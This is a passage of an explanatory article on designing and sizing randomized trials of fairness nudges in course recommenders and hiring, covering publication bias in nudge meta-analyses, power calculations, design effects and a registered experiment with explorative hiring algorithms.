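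Among interviewed applicants in the control group, non-white people were 2.9 percentage points less likely than white people to get an offer, while women were 1.9 points more likely than men. Showing managers their own figures beside their peers' raised non-white applicants' chance of an offer by 2.3 points (p < 0.05) but lowered women's by 2.4 points (p < 0.10). The racial gap nearly closed, and the gender gap slightly reversed. A company that wanted equal offer rates might be pleased with both changes, but one that wanted more women in a division where they made up 22% of applicants would not, and it would have missed the drop in women's offers if it had measured only race.

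These effects are uncertain because only 129 of the 478 managers with vacancies (27%) opened the link. The figures above compare managers who opened it in the nudge arms with all managers in the control arm, and managers who open such links may differ from those who ignore them. When Flory and colleagues compared only managers who had opened the link, none of the nudges had a significant effect on offers or hires.

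The safest comparison includes everyone assigned to each arm, which statisticians call intention to treat. It usually gives a smaller effect, but that is the effect the company would get by sending the emails to all its managers.

### When a nudge retrains the recommender

Users' responses to a nudge can also become training data. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted to discourage late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed for a randomly chosen group of users. In the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

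Luo and colleagues think this happened because the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. Those users' responses to the reminders corrected its estimate of their tastes, and it kept recommending similar videos.

A fairness nudge could have lasting effects in the same way. Retraining a recommender on users' refusals can restore its old pattern, but if previews lead women to enrol in engineering, a retrained recommender may suggest it to more women. A trial that records only the first choice would miss both effects.

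The arms can also contaminate each other if one model serves and learns from both. The nudged students' choices will then change the lists shown to students in the other arm, and the measured difference will shrink. The designer can freeze the model to measure the direct effect, then train a separate copy on each arm's data to estimate later effects.

Effects on users may also fade. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-regulation, says that the effect of regularly sending households reports on their energy use declines by 10–20% a year once the reports stop. The course trial should therefore include a later enrolment period without previews.

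### How large an effect to expect

Meta-analyses of nudges usually report the effect as *d*, the difference between the nudged and control groups in standard deviations. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average *d* of 0.45, or 0.43 after later corrections to the data. It also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

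Studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which makes the published average effect too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the corrected data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using statistical models that estimate how many such results are missing. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14. It was 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study.

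For a yes-or-no choice, an effect of *d* multiplies the odds of a yes by roughly e^(1.81*d*). The table uses this rule to show what the estimates would mean for a recommender whose suggestions users accept 28% of the time:

| Estimate | *d* | Acceptance with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| All nudges, no correction for publication bias | 0.43 | 46% |
| All nudges, corrected | 0.04 | 29% |
| All nudges, corrected, most precise results | 0.11 | 32% |
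| Changes to order, defaults or effort, corrected, most precise results | 0.23 | 37% |
| Changes to information, corrected, most precise results | 0.00 | 28% |

The estimate for order, defaults and effort is very uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.49, which would mean an acceptance rate between 28% and 49%.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero reading. True effects differ widely between nudges, and the models assume they are spread symmetrically around the corrected average. If that average is near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. In the models, publication bias explains the shortage of negative results. Replication Index points out that most nudges might instead have small positive effects and a few have large ones. Its analysis of only the positive results gives a corrected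 average of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60).

The objection to the symmetry assumption is fair, but 0.37 is the wrong number for planning a trial. The average of the positive results will be above zero even if nudges do nothing on average, and a designer can't know in advance whether her nudge will succeed. The two sides also agree more than their main claims suggest, since Maier and colleagues accept in their letter that some nudges may work.

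Later work has not settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a 2025 synthesis by Hu and colleagues of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The average effect was 0.27, but it dropped to 0.004 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such corrections can lower the estimate too much.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided much of the problem by obtaining the records of every trial that two American "nudge units" had run. These teams test behavioural ideas for government agencies, for example by rewording a letter.

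| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Typical (median) number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average take-up without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

In the final version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples make worse. Suppose a nudge really raises acceptance from 28% to 29.4%. With 484 people per arm, an increase is significant only if the estimate is at least 5.7 points. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate of this nudge's benefit will be at least four times the true effect.

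Even 1.4 points may be slightly too high. Maier and colleagues (2024) found inconclusive statistical evidence that some negative results were missing from the nudge units' data. But DellaVigna and Linos left out changes of default, which tend to have larger effects than letters and emails.

A designer should therefore plan for an effect of one to four points from a message or preview. Changing the order or default may have a larger effect, as fair ranking did in the TaskRabbit study. But *Emotion Beyond Bias* also cites research in which the effect of a nudge depended on whether people already wanted the option. Users who have been declining corrected recommendations may not want them, which is a reason to expect results near the bottom of the one-to-four-point range.

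### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For acceptance rates *p₁* without the nudge and *p₂* with it, the number of people per arm is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If we treat the career study's average acceptance scores for its two recommenders (about 0.28 and 0.37) as percentages, a nudge that closed the whole gap would need:

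7.85 × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.37 × 0.63) / 0.09² = 421 people per arm

Smaller effects need far larger samples because the difference is squared:

| Acceptance without and with the nudge | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 28% and 37% | About 420 |
| 28% and 32% | About 2,060 |
| 28% and 29.4% | About 16,400 |

The required sample size also depends on the starting rate. Detecting a rise of 1.4 percentage points from 17.2%, the average starting rate in the nudge units' trials, would take about 11,800 people per arm.

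Detecting a change in the gap between women and men takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large change in overall acceptance, because the calculation involves four groups instead of two, each half the size of an arm. Detecting a nine-point change in the gap would take about 1,700 people per arm. A university with 1,000 undecided students could run a useful test of a large effect on acceptance, but it would learn little about the gap unless it pooled data from several years or worked with other universities.

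### When each person gives several answers

The formula assumes that every answer comes from a different person. When each student responds to several suggestions, her answers are not independent, as in the career study. To correct for this, the designer multiplies the number of answers by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is the correlation between them. For a rise from 28% to 37% with three answers each:

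| Correlation | Answers per arm | Students per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 421 | 141 |
| 0.3 | 674 | 225 |
| 0.5 | 842 | 281 |
| 1 | 1,263 | 421 |

Asking each student more questions has diminishing returns. If the correlation between a student's answers is 0.3, the test would still need about 130 students per arm, even with 100 answers from each.

Hiring trials are harder because each manager judges many applicants. If each manager judges about 20 applicants and the correlation between decisions by the same manager is only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Detecting a rise from 28% to 29.4% would then take about 32,000 applicants and 1,600 managers per arm. Few employers have that many, so most can test only for larger effects.

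The analysis also has to account for each person giving several answers. The simplest way is to average each person's answers and compare the averages between arms. Everyone should make the same number of decisions, because unequal numbers can make bias seem to shrink, as probably happened in the parole experiment.

### A registered experiment on following hiring algorithms

*Can exploratory algorithms reduce discrimination in hiring?* (Baumann and Kübler, 2025) is a registered experiment that measures whether managers follow an algorithm and whom they hire. It was due to end on 26 August 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

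Over several rounds, participants act as managers and hire men or women to take a sports quiz. Men usually do better at sports trivia, but Baumann and Kübler designed this quiz so that they do not. Managers see only how the people they hired performed, so a manager who expects men to do better can discover her mistake only by hiring women.

The researchers randomly assign each manager to one of three arms:

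- No algorithm
- An "exploitative" algorithm, which favours the group that has performed better so far
- An "explorative" algorithm, which encourages hiring from the group that the manager has tried less

Suppose the first man a manager hires scores 7 and the first woman scores 5. An exploitative algorithm would recommend another man, and if she kept following it, she might never learn that most women score 7 too. An explorative algorithm would recommend a woman again once she had hired more men. Unlike the corrections described earlier, this algorithm helps the manager gather evidence that could change her mind.

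The main outcomes are the numbers of men and women hired and the number of times a manager's choice matches the recommendation. Both are needed because managers could follow the exploitative algorithm closely and hire few women, or ignore the explorative one and hire many. Some choices will match by coincidence. The researchers could estimate how many by checking how often managers who saw no recommendations chose what each algorithm would have recommended. If those managers match the explorative algorithm 50% of the time and managers who see its advice match it 60% of the time, the advice changed about 10% of choices.

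Baumann and Kübler also plan to record managers' bonuses and their beliefs about men's and women's ability. The bonuses could measure decision quality if they depend on how well the managers' hires perform. The registration does not list a separate count of wrong recommendations that managers reject.

The researchers plan to run a pilot with 40 managers per arm and use the effect they find to set the main experiment's sample size. If each manager made only one choice, the difference between two arms would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Several rounds of choices would narrow that, but if the pilot overestimated the effect by chance, the main experiment would still be too small. Basing the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter to an employer would be safer.

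*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, an earlier experiment that Kübler worked on, suggests a nudge to add to this design. Managers chose whether to delegate their hiring decisions to an algorithm. They were overconfident on average, and feedback on how well they had picked the best workers made them more willing to delegate, but details of how the algorithm worked did not. A fourth arm could combine the explorative algorithm with that feedback and be compared with the explorative arm without it.
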